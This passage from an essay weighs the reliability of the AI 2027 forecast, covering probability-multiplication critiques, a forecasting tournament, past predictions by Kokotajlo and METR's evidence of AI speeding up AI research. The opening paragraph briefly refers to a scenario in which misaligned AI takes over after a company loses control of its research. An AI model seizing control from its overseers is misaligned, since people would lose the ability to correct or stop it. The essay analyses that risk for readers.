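Multiplying the probabilities of every event in the story can make a takeover look too unlikely. If a critic splits the story into 20 events and gives each a 70% chance, the product is less than 0.1%, but that estimates the chance of the exact plot, which nobody expected to come true. Most of those events aren't necessary for a takeover, which could happen even if China never stole Agent-2's weights and the committee never voted. The events are also linked, since a company that has already lost control of its research is more likely to miss the next warning. Lifland said the team had tried to choose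 the most likely option only for high-level matters such as misalignment and government involvement.

### From trends to unprecedented events

A good record on trends may also be weak evidence of accuracy about events that have never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about dangers to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results of the first 38 questions. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their long-term risk estimates. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

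The tournament is a useful warning that being right about 2025 doesn't make someone reliable about 2030, and AI 2027's forecasts up to the end of 2026 relied heavily on extending trends. But the tournament compared people, and its questions also covered subjects such as the price of green hydrogen, so it doesn't rule out that one well-chosen observation could distinguish between two theories of AI. The sceptics weren't reliable either. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

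Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, which he conceded. AI 2027 has a similar record, and its worst misses are on Chinese policy and public opinion. Its later chapters depend on how governments, executives and the public react, so they rely on the kind of forecast he has been worse at.

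The forecasters reply that they don't simply extend trends into 2027, because their model includes the feedback from AI doing AI research. METR's report suggests that this feedback has begun, which supports the mechanism. But a model built to predict the feedback badly underestimated its strength in a forecast made less than three months ahead, so the dates it now gives for 2027 could be wrong by years.
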